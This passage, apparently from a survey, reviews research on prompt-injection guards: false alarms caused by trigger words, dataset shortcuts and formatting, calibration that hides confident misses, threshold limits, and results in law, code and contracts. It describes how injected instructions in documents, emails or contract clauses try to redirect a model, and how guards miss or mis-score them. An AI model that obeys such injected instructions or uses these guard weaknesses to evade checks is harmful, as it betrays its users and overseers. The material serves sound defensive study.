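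GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. The sentences include everyday questions, programming questions and fiction, and some are in languages such as Chinese and Russian. A further check by the model and a manual review were meant to exclude any sentence that contained an injection.

The table gives the main results, converted from accuracy to the share of texts each guard flagged.

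| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary benign text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAI v2, which flagged three times as many NotInject sentences as ordinary benign texts. The three guards at the top of the table also flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary texts, so trigger words can explain only part of their false alarms.

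Li and Liu compare the guards with random guessing, which would be right on half of the NotInject sentences. That baseline is a little misleading because every NotInject sentence is benign, so a guard that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close, flagging just one sentence, but it caught only 28.3% of attacks. A NotInject result therefore means little without the guard's recall.

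### How InjecGuard finds its own trigger words

Li and Liu's own guard, InjecGuard, is a small encoder. They first trained it in the usual way on about 61,000 benign texts and 15,700 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Then they applied a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free:

1. They gave the trained guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can hardly be an attack, so any token the guard flagged had become a trigger.
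2. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 benign texts containing random combinations of one, two or three of those tokens.
3. They added the texts to the training data and trained a new guard from scratch.

The method can therefore correct triggers that nobody thought to list. But because it tests one token at a time, it can't detect when a guard is reacting to a phrase, a layout or a position in the document.

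Before the correction, Li and Liu added 435 generated injections to the training data in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and log files. This raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it also raised the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%. The correction then cut that share to 12.7% and raised recall slightly, to 77.4%. When they fine-tuned the existing guard on the correction's new texts instead of retraining from scratch, it still flagged 31.9%. They also tested an existing general method for preventing shortcuts, which reduced false alarms on NotInject almost as much but lowered recall to 65.5%.

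The paper's abstract gives InjecGuard a 30.8% improvement over the best existing model. This is a relative gain over ProtectAI v2, the best open model in the comparison. InjecGuard averaged 83.5% accuracy on the three kinds of text, about 20 percentage points above ProtectAI v2's 63.8%. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the version published under the guard's new name, reports a gain of 30.4%.

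Some of the improvement on NotInject may come from familiarity with the test's style, because the same model wrote the corrective texts and the test sentences, and both use one, two or three trigger words. InjecGuard still flagged 14.3% of ordinary benign text, slightly more than ProtectAI v2 did. Under the name PIGuard, it also raised many false alarms in Liu's AgentDojo test. Removing trigger words clearly helped, but other causes of false alarms remained.

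### Position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Li, Yu and colleagues looked for other kinds of shortcuts. Most of their study, which appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is about language models fine-tuned to resist injection. Such a model has no separate guard. It reads the whole prompt and must carry out the legitimate task while ignoring injected instructions. The team tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign.

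The position test put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and counted any reply without an extractable answer, including an empty one, as a refusal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions.

The 90% figure should be interpreted carefully because the Llama prompts put the second question in a separate section labeled as input, and StruQ trains a model to prioritize its instruction section over data. Ignoring a question there is partly what the training was for. The Mistral prompts had no such division, but Mistral with SecAlign still refused 89.6% of the second questions and only 1.1% of the first. The position shortcut therefore seems real, at least for that model.

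The trigger-word test also covered five separate guards, which showed the largest effects. According to the abstract, one trigger token can increase false refusals by up to 50%, but this test used the NotInject sentences with three trigger words. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary benign prompts and 58.5% of these sentences, an increase of 49.4 points. None of the fine-tuned language models, which had to classify each prompt as an injection or not, wrongly flagged more than 16%.

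That comparison uses two different sets of prompts, so something other than the trigger words could explain the increase. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore removed the trigger words from the NotInject sentences and ran the guards again.

| Guard | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Sentences with three trigger words flagged | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
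| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for about 30 of the 40 extra points for ProtectAI v2 but only 11 of 49 for LakeraGuard, so most of LakeraGuard's false alarms on these sentences must have another cause. In Li and Liu's test, LakeraGuard flagged 12.4% of all NotInject sentences. Even if all of those were in the three-word group, it would have flagged only 37% of that group, so either LakeraGuard had changed since 2024 or the two teams had set it up differently.

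The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker. The abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 40% on questions unlike the training data. In the detailed results, average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell by at most 18.8 points, from 31.6% to 12.8%. Three of the four averages for fine-tuned models match those from the position test, where the questions came in pairs, so much of the loss may come from position rather than topic. One of the benchmarks, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, could not show a loss because the original models had solved none of them.

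Only the trigger-word result applies directly to guards. A guard doesn't have to answer the questions it reads, so the refusal rates from the position test can't predict its false positive rate. A guard could still learn to rely on position if attacks always came at the end of its training documents. Developers can avoid this by inserting injections at random positions, as Chen, Cao and colleagues did for WebAgentGuard.

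### Leaving out a whole dataset

Trigger words are easy to test because people can list them. A guard may also rely on features that nobody has thought of, and an ordinary test won't reveal this if its data come from the same sources as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this matters with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

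Fomin, of the security company Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets. For testing, Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so a classifier that recognizes one of those eleven sources can label its texts correctly from the source alone.

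The main classifier was a linear probe that reads the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the mixed data at random into training and test portions, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Probes on three other models lost 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Individual datasets differed widely from the average. For six of them, Fomin could compare accuracy on new texts from a familiar source with accuracy when that source was missing from training. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The loss on one model was also a poor predictor of the loss on another. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool responses, out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, but the probe on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none.

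### How many features are shortcuts

To see what the probe relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally each number, or feature, stands for one recognizable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe with each dataset i left out, recorded the new weight w_j^(−i), and calculated

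r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

An r_j close to 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative r_j means the weight depends on one particular dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut when r_j is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% in Gemma 3 27B.

Six of the 14 features were much more active on attacks than on benign text, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack if judged by activity alone. A separate classifier using the autoencoder's features identified a text's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

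The 28% figure depends on the cutoff. It would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. The definition would also count a feature as a shortcut if it reflected a real attack technique that only one dataset contained. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 point because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the loss in performance.

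### Existing guards on indirect attacks

Fomin also ran existing guards on the whole collection. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections with an FPR of 0.4%, Llama Guard caught 27.4% with an FPR of 3.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge caught 7.1% with an FPR of 4.4%. Fomin's probe, tested only on datasets it wasn't trained on, caught 53.1% with an FPR of 3.7%.

The judge's result depended heavily on how Fomin worded its instructions. On a smaller test, with one version, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections with an FPR of 1.4%. With another, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% with an FPR of 18.9% and flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from the BIPIA benchmark.

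The low detection rates may partly reflect a disagreement about labels. More than half of the indirect attacks came from BIPIA. Biswas (2026) points out in *Confidently Wrong* that many of BIPIA's injected instructions are ordinary requests, such as one to recommend a book, and that a guard may be right to score them low.

### Why average calibration can hide confident misses

A guard's score looks like a probability, and applications may treat it as one. A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts it scores at 0.2, about 20% really are attacks. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort texts into groups, or bins, by score. The calibration error is

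sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of attacks in b|,

where n_b is the number of texts in a bin and N is the total. Biswas shows that this average can hide attacks that a guard has confidently passed. If m attacks get scores near zero, they can add at most m/N to the error. A hundred such misses among 100,000 texts would add no more than 0.001, and adding more benign texts reduces even that.

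Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For scams and misinformation injected into documents, the larger Prompt Guard had a low calibration error overall, 0.062, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone, because it gave them an average score of only about 0.09. Attacks made up just 60 of the 838 texts in that test, so their error could add only about 0.065 to the overall figure.

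The attack-only figure measures how low the guard scores attacks, which isn't quite the same as measuring calibration. A guard that gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. That guard couldn't tell attacks from harmless text, whereas the larger Prompt Guard, with its threshold at 0.004, caught 78% of these attacks while flagging 14.5% of the harmless documents. Prompt Guard's low scores are mainly a problem for applications that treat them as probabilities or use a threshold such as 0.5.

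Biswas also reports that the guards were between 99% and 100% confident that the attacks they missed were benign, on every kind of attack with enough misses to measure. The thresholds explain much of this, because they ranged from 0.004 to 0.028 and any missed attack had to score below 0.028. Still, the misses scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average.

Those scores matter for systems that send uncertain cases to a slower second check. An attack with a score of 0.002 would be treated as clearly harmless and never reach that check. Many of the missed attacks also worked. When Biswas ran the injections against two small language models with no other defense, about two in five succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

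### Harmful topics or injected instructions?

Biswas then tested whether these guards respond to harmful topics or to instructions that appear where they don't belong. The experiment used openly harmful instructions and innocently worded ones that would change how the model did its task. The guards scored each instruction alone and again inside an ordinary document. A guard that recognized indirect injections by their structure should give the instruction a higher score when it is inside the document.

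| Guard | Innocent wording, alone | Innocent wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Scores fell in five of the six comparisons and rose by only 0.004 in the sixth. The larger Prompt Guard responded mostly to harmful wording and scored innocently worded instructions near zero, whether they stood alone or inside a document. ProtectAI v2 scored the innocently worded instructions higher than the harmful ones when they stood alone, but their scores dropped when they were placed in a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower its scores, so the document's length did not cause the drop.

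Biswas concludes that the guards respond to content, not structure. That conclusion fits the larger Prompt Guard well, but ProtectAI v2 seems to respond to the form of a bare command, which is a different shortcut. Neither guard had learned to recognize an instruction that is out of place.

### Both errors from the same cause

A guard that relies on a surface feature will flag harmless text that has the feature and miss attacks that lack it. Fomin's results on emails show how the choice of training data can produce either error. Fomin used 10,000 harmless emails from Enron and about 10,000 emails with injected instructions from a Microsoft security contest. The probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. In the second case, most of the remaining training emails were attacks, so the probe had probably learned to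 associate the email format with attacks. When Fomin left out the contest emails instead, the probe missed 28.6% of the attacks in them.

A similar effect appears in the probe's misses on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Every Mosscap text begins with the same instructions to the chatbot, which makes the dataset easy to recognize. The probe missed 0.5% of Mosscap attacks when it was trained on others like them and 20.6% when it wasn't.

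Biswas set ProtectAI v2's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign prompts in another dataset. At that threshold, it flagged 39.7% of harmless BIPIA documents and missed 69.3% of the innocently worded injections placed in such documents. Its AUROC was 0.424, so it tended to score the harmless documents higher than the attacks. On NotInject, it flagged 46% of the harmless sentences, while the larger Prompt Guard model flagged 19% and the smaller one flagged 13%.

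The evidence that shortcuts cause these errors is strongest for trigger words, because false alarms fell when Li, Yu and colleagues removed the words. For features that distinguish one dataset from another, the evidence is still mostly correlational.

If both errors come from the same shortcut, better training data could reduce them together, which a change of threshold can't do. InjecGuard's correction is a modest example: it cut false alarms on NotInject by almost two thirds while recall rose by 1.4 points. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) reports large reductions in both errors after training a guard on generated examples that account for the application's context. Those reductions were measured on test data from the paper's own generator, though it reports that the guard also did well on outside benchmarks.

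## Can better data, larger models or another threshold remove the false alarms?

If guards flag harmless text because of shortcuts in their training data, better data should help. A larger model might also learn a subtler rule from the same data, and changing the threshold needs no retraining. The most encouraging evidence on data and model size comes from PromptShield, a benchmark and guard that Jacob and colleagues published in 2025.

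### Recall at very low false-positive rates

Jacob and colleagues divide inputs into conversational and application-structured. Conversational inputs are what people type into a chatbot, and the team treats them all as benign. Application-structured inputs combine a developer's instruction with outside data, so they can contain injections. The team created most of the attacks by applying four known methods to ordinary data, and took the rest from an earlier benchmark and a public hacking contest.

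The training and evaluation texts come from different datasets and use different stock phrases to introduce an injected instruction, so a guard can't score well by memorizing them. However, both sets use the same four attack methods. The team fine-tuned six models on 20,000 texts, about half of them attacks, and tested them on about 24,000. The table shows recall at three false-positive rates (FPRs), with the older guard InjecGuard for comparison.

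| Guard | Parameters | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard (DeBERTa) | 184 million | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-large) | 751 million | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.2) | 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
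| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The first two guards start from the same encoder, DeBERTa, so the difference between them comes mainly from training. PromptShield's data doubled recall at a 1% FPR and raised it almost fivefold at 0.1%. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the four attack methods. The second row shows 0% because no usable threshold brought that guard's FPR down to 0.05%.

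Size helped too, though not consistently. The 223-million-parameter model beat two larger ones at a 1% FPR, but the 8-billion-parameter model did much better than all the others at every rate.

Adding training data helped less at the strictest setting, a 0.05% false-positive rate (FPR). At a 1% FPR, the largest model's recall rose from 62.0% with 1,000 training texts to 89.6% with 5,000 and 94.8% with 20,000. At a 0.05% FPR, it rose from 20.9% to 50.7% by 5,000 texts and then stopped improving.

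Training on conversational text reduced false alarms on chat messages, but the classifier also caught fewer attacks. Jacob and colleagues trained versions with and without this text and set both versions' thresholds to flag 0.05% of benign application inputs. The version trained with it flagged 0.06% of chat messages, compared with 0.32% for the other version, but caught 53.7% of attacks, compared with 70.9%.

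These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and says it should have used separate validation data. The strictest results also depend on very few texts. Even if all 24,000 evaluation texts had been benign, a 0.05% FPR would mean only 12 false alarms. Most importantly, the benign texts were ordinary chats, tasks and programming problems. The team added no benign look-alikes, so the results can't show whether better data or a larger model stops a guard from flagging them.

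### How PIDS-Bench tests benign look-alikes

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, measures this directly. Its main collection has 35,000 English texts, slightly more than half of them attacks. The attacks come from three public datasets and a set of generated variants. The benign texts are mostly GPT-4o-mini rewordings of requests from four public collections. Shire and Kim split the texts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing, and kept all rewordings of a text in the same split.

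They then assembled 1,472 benign look-alikes that appear nowhere in the main collection:

- **872 external prompts** from three public collections of chatbot requests and conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 664 of them, OpenAssistant 140 and Dolly 68. Shire and Kim selected prompts by topic, such as security, system prompts or instructions, and not by whether a guard had flagged them.
- **600 authored prompts** written for the test, with 75 in each of eight groups. The groups include security education, guardrail design, technical documentation and harmless role-play.

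A false-positive test depends on correct benign labels, so Shire and Kim audited a sample of 200 look-alikes. The first author judged 197 benign and three not clearly benign. A second person labeled the same 200 without seeing the first labels or any guard's verdicts, and agreed on 199. Shire and Kim put the label error at 0.5%, based on the one disagreement. Counting the three doubtful texts instead gives 1.5%, with an upper limit of about 4.3% at 95% confidence. Either figure is far too low to explain the false-positive rates in the test, though neither annotator was independent of the project.

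The two annotators agreed much less often about which texts were close to security topics, matching on 75.5% of them. The first author put 129 of the 200 in that category. Many of the "look-alikes" may therefore be fairly ordinary requests, which would make the false alarms harder to excuse.

Shire and Kim trained three guards on the main collection: a linear classifier that weighs words and word pairs, and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each one five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also tested four released guards without retraining them.

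### High F1 with many false alarms

Researchers often rank guards by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. But precision depends on which benign texts are in the test, so a guard can have a high F1 when those texts are ordinary and still flag many benign texts that resemble injections.

| Guard | F1 on the ordinary test | External look-alikes flagged | Authored look-alikes flagged |
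|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Linear classifier, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of ordinary benign text but nearly a third of the external look-alikes. Shire and Kim warn against close comparisons between the guards they trained and the released ones, which have different training data and threshold rules. Still, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 8.3% of the external look-alikes while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so a false-positive rate near 30% on those look-alikes is not inevitable, even for a small encoder. ProtectAI v2 did much worse on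 the authored prompts.

Vocabulary explains some of the false alarms. Shire and Kim's simple keyword rules caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged no ordinary benign text, but they flagged 22.9% of the benign text that resembles attacks.

Sentence structure also seems to matter. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of external prompts explicitly phrased like instructions, such as requests to play a character or run a script, and 24.7% of the others. The difference remained when Shire and Kim compared prompts from a single source.

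Formatting made the problem worse. Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of the look-alikes, each in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them when they were inside JSON, a data format that software tools often return, 79.6% when they had other text around them, and 91.8% when they followed a prefix that resembled a system prompt. Independent annotators did not check that the new versions were still clearly benign, and the prefix is the most likely of the three formats to have made them less clearly benign.

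### Why moving the threshold fails

Shire and Kim next looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged at most 10% of the external look-alikes. Even 10% would be far too high for many applications, but none of the three trained guards got that low. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest share of look-alikes flagged averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the linear classifier. The best single training run, of DistilBERT, flagged 12.3%.

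In one DeBERTa run, a higher threshold would remove few false alarms because the guard gave most of the look-alikes it wrongly flagged the same high scores as attacks. Of all the look-alikes, 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower and 32.1% scored 0.9 or higher, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would cut the share flagged only from about 37% to about 32%.

A threshold above 0.9 could still help if the attacks scored even higher than the look-alikes. Neural guards sometimes need such extreme thresholds. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold of Meta's first PromptGuard from 0.5 to 0.99988 to cut its FPR from 2.9% to about 1%, which also cut its recall from 22.8% to 12.8%.

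Shire and Kim chose their operating thresholds in steps of 0.002. If they used the same steps when searching for a better threshold, they tested nothing between 0.998 and 1 and may have missed a somewhat better setting for the two encoders. The step size is less likely to explain the linear classifier's result, because that classifier's scores seem less extreme. For example, it gave 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists attack.

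Choosing a threshold on ordinary data doesn't remove the false alarms either. For each training run, Shire and Kim picked the threshold with the best F1 on the validation texts. Across DeBERTa's five runs, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, yet F1 and the false-positive rate hardly changed. Ordinary validation data contain too few borderline texts to determine where the threshold should be.

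They also tried temperature scaling, which makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme. If z is the guard's raw output before conversion to a probability, the new score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

The constant T was about 2 for DeBERTa. Dividing by it cut the guard's calibration error from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but the share of look-alikes flagged stayed at 38.3%. Dividing every z by the same positive number can't change the order of the texts, and a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. To stop confusing look-alikes with attacks, a guard has to rank them differently, which requires retraining or a different model.

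### Retraining on 419 benign look-alikes

Shire and Kim then added 419 benign look-alikes to the training data and retrained both encoders. The new examples resembled the authored test prompts but did not overlap with them.

| Guard | Test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Authored | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | External | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Authored | 48.4% | 1.2% |
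| DistilBERT | External | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The new examples made up only about 1.5% of the training data, but they almost eliminated false alarms on the authored prompts. On the external prompts, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate hardly changed, and DistilBERT's drop of seven points could be due to chance, given how much its five runs varied. F1 stayed the same for both guards on the ordinary test but fell slightly on text from specialized fields.

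Using more of these examples did not help. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419, and the rate on external prompts showed no trend. The guards had apparently learned the style of the authored prompts rather than the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. Testing only on authored prompts would have made the problem look solved. PIGuard's gains on NotInject warrant similar caution.

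The remaining false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. At its chosen threshold, the original DeBERTa guard flagged about 1.3% of ordinary benign text, which is enough to reduce its precision to 7% at one attack per thousand inputs. That figure assumes that all the benign traffic is ordinary. Suppose instead that 5% of it resembled the external look-alikes, of which the guard flags about 31%. The overall FPR would rise to

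0.95 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 31% ≈ 2.8%,

and precision would fall from 7% to about 3%. The 5% is only an illustration. Shire and Kim do not estimate how common such prompts are in real traffic, so the 31% figure can't serve as a forecast of any product's FPR.

### Would matched data or a larger model do better?

PIDS-Bench shows that moving the threshold and adding authored look-alikes both failed, but it doesn't show that every remedy would. The guards that Shire and Kim trained were small, the texts were single English messages, and the attackers did not adapt. Shire and Kim also acknowledge that they did not try training on look-alikes that resembled the external prompts.

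Their results by source are some evidence that this would help. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the LMSYS prompts, 18.3% of the OpenAssistant prompts and 4.7% of the Dolly prompts. Its training data included reworded texts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS. But familiarity can't fully explain the differences, because OpenAssistant supplied more than twice as many training texts as Dolly and its prompts were still flagged more often.

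Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, tested matched training data more directly, though on a smaller scale. They trained a simple linear classifier on email attacks from a Microsoft contest and on the BIPIA benchmark. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless NotInject sentences. When they added some NotInject sentences to the training data and tested on others, the rate fell to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold after training worked much worse. When the false positive rate on NotInject was cut to about 5% this way, recall on BIPIA attacks was 36.9%.

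So matched look-alikes can remove false alarms with little effort, at least in an easy case. The training and test sentences were very similar because all the NotInject sentences use the same short list of trigger words. Real users' prompts vary far more, and a developer would have to keep collecting them as usage changed.

A low false-alarm rate on matched text also did not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar attacks. Hashmi and colleagues built a fuller system that also checks whether an email requests an action the user did not ask for. At a strict threshold, it flagged 2.1% of NotInject sentences but caught only 2.3% of 1,272 attacks on agents in a dataset from NVIDIA. A version with a looser threshold caught all of those attacks but flagged 27.7% of the NotInject sentences.

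GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose language model that the team used as a judge without further training, did much better on the same two tests. It flagged 1.5% of NotInject sentences and caught 75.2% of the NVIDIA attacks. On BIPIA it did worse than the strict version of the team's system, with an F1 of 0.630 compared with 0.732. These results and PromptShield's suggest that larger models can improve the trade-off. But the largest guard in PIDS-Bench has 1 billion parameters, so the benchmark doesn't show how a larger one would handle the external prompts.

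However, larger models alone don't fix poor performance on unfamiliar data. Fomin found that probes on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters all did worse on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and partial results from a 70-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. Fomin also tried standard remedies, including adversarial training, giving some examples more weight, and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap. One possible reason is that the parts of a model's hidden state that identify a dataset overlap with the parts that help identify an attack, so removing the first can damage the second.

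### When a detected attack would have failed anyway

All the results so far count a flag as correct whenever the text contains an injection. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question this rule in *BASIS*. If someone hides an instruction in a customer review and the protected model would have ignored it, blocking the review prevents no harm and leaves the user's task unfinished.

They therefore divide inputs into three groups: clean inputs, resisted attacks and successful attacks. The ordinary FPR covers only clean inputs. For resisted attacks, they define a separate rate:

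FPR-S = resisted attacks that the guard rejects / all resisted attacks.

A guard that detects every injection perfectly has an FPR-S of 100%, although its ordinary FPR may be zero.

Their guard, BASIS, reads the attention of the protected model before the model starts to answer. A language model has many attention heads, components that each spread a total weight of 1 over the text so far. For each head, BASIS adds up the weight on the developer's instruction, S_ins, and the weight on the outside data, S_data. It then calculates

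ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A low ρ means that the head attends mostly to the data.

Two linear probes use these ratios. The first estimates whether the input contains an injection, and the second estimates whether the model will follow it. Qin and colleagues trained the second probe only on attacks, after running the model to see which ones worked. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

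The team tested six models on four tasks, with six versions of the developer's instructions for each task. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified texts as positive or negative, with 500 attacks against each version of the instructions. The model resisted between 235 and 500 of them, depending on the version. Guards that only detect injections rejected 86% to 100% of the attacks the model resisted, while BASIS rejected 0% to 12.4%. In its worst case for security, BASIS let through 19 of the 265 attacks that would have succeeded, or about 7%.

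Its best results are due to the instructions rather than the guard. With the two most protective versions of the instructions, which repeat the task after the data, the model resisted all 500 attacks by itself, so a system with no guard would have done equally well.

Results were also weaker on harder tasks. When the larger Qwen3-32B translated text, BASIS rejected 22% to 38% of the attacks that the model resisted. With one version of the instructions, it let through 94 (about 26%) of the 359 attacks that would have succeeded. Injections were easy to detect in all these tests, so a guard that rejected every injection would have stopped all of these attacks. BASIS let some successful attacks through in exchange for completing more tasks.

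Each attack simply told the model to output a fixed phrase, and the team counted it as successful if the model did so. Predicting whether an agent will misuse a tool several steps later could be much harder. When the team gave an attacker access to the probes' scores, 24% of 50 attacks both worked and got past the guard. BASIS also needs access to the model's internal activity, and its second probe has to be trained for each model because one model may obey an attack that another resists.

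BASIS raised almost no false alarms on clean inputs, but these were ordinary sentences, news articles and passages. Qin and colleagues did not test it on benign text that resembles an attack. BASIS might let such text through, because text that merely discusses an attack shouldn't take control of the model, but its second probe never saw benign text in training.

The new definition also helps little when attacks on a product are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are attacks and the model resists 900 of them, letting those 900 through would save at most 900 tasks, while a 1% FPR would still block 9,990 clean inputs. The benefit would be greater where attacks are common and arrive inside material that people need, such as customer reviews or a public inbox. In those cases, an application could let a resisted attack through and still use the first probe's score to report it.

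## How does the trade-off change in law, medicine, code and security work?

Specialized fields are hard for a general guard because they produce a lot of harmless text that resembles an attack. Contracts are largely commands about what each party shall do. Court rulings quote orders, software manuals list commands to run, and security reports describe attacks. A guard that relies on surface cues may flag all of these and still miss an attack written in the field's own style.

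In a typical example, the defense in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages. Most of these contained instruction-like language, as in technical documentation that describes system commands.

### Four fields in PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's benchmark, includes 250 benign texts and 250 attacks for each of four fields. The benign texts come from medical questions and answers, European Court of Human Rights cases, questions about company finances, and code. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in each field's vocabulary. The table shows the false-positive rate (FPR) and recall of two guards that Shire and Kim trained on general text. The DistilBERT figures are averages over five training runs.

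| Field | DistilBERT FPR | DistilBERT recall | Linear classifier FPR | Linear classifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

Both guards flagged about a quarter of the legal texts and almost none of the medical ones. In code, DistilBERT had the opposite problem. It rarely flagged harmless text but missed more than half of the attacks. Neither problem is visible in its overall F1 of 0.889 across all four fields.

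DistilBERT's legal result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. Retraining the same guard on the same data could therefore produce a much better or worse one by chance. Shire and Kim treat the 25.4% as evidence of a problem, not as a precise estimate.

A sample of 250 benign texts per field is large enough to reveal a high false positive rate. The linear classifier flagged 63 of the 250 legal texts, so its true rate on such texts is roughly 20% to 31%. The sample is too small to show that a guard is safe to deploy, because even zero false positives on 250 medical texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. The benign texts in each field also come from a single source, and results on human-rights cases may be a poor guide to how a guard would handle a sales contract.

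### Contracts

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), a paper from Ivo AI, tested eleven guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The attacker is the other party to the contract, who can add a clause telling an AI reviewer what to conclude.

The team split each contract into chunks short enough for the guard to read, and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk scored above the default threshold of 0.5. To measure detection, they added nine attacks to 60 contracts from each collection and used a stricter threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate. The table shows five of the guards and a simple filter that looks for five word patterns.

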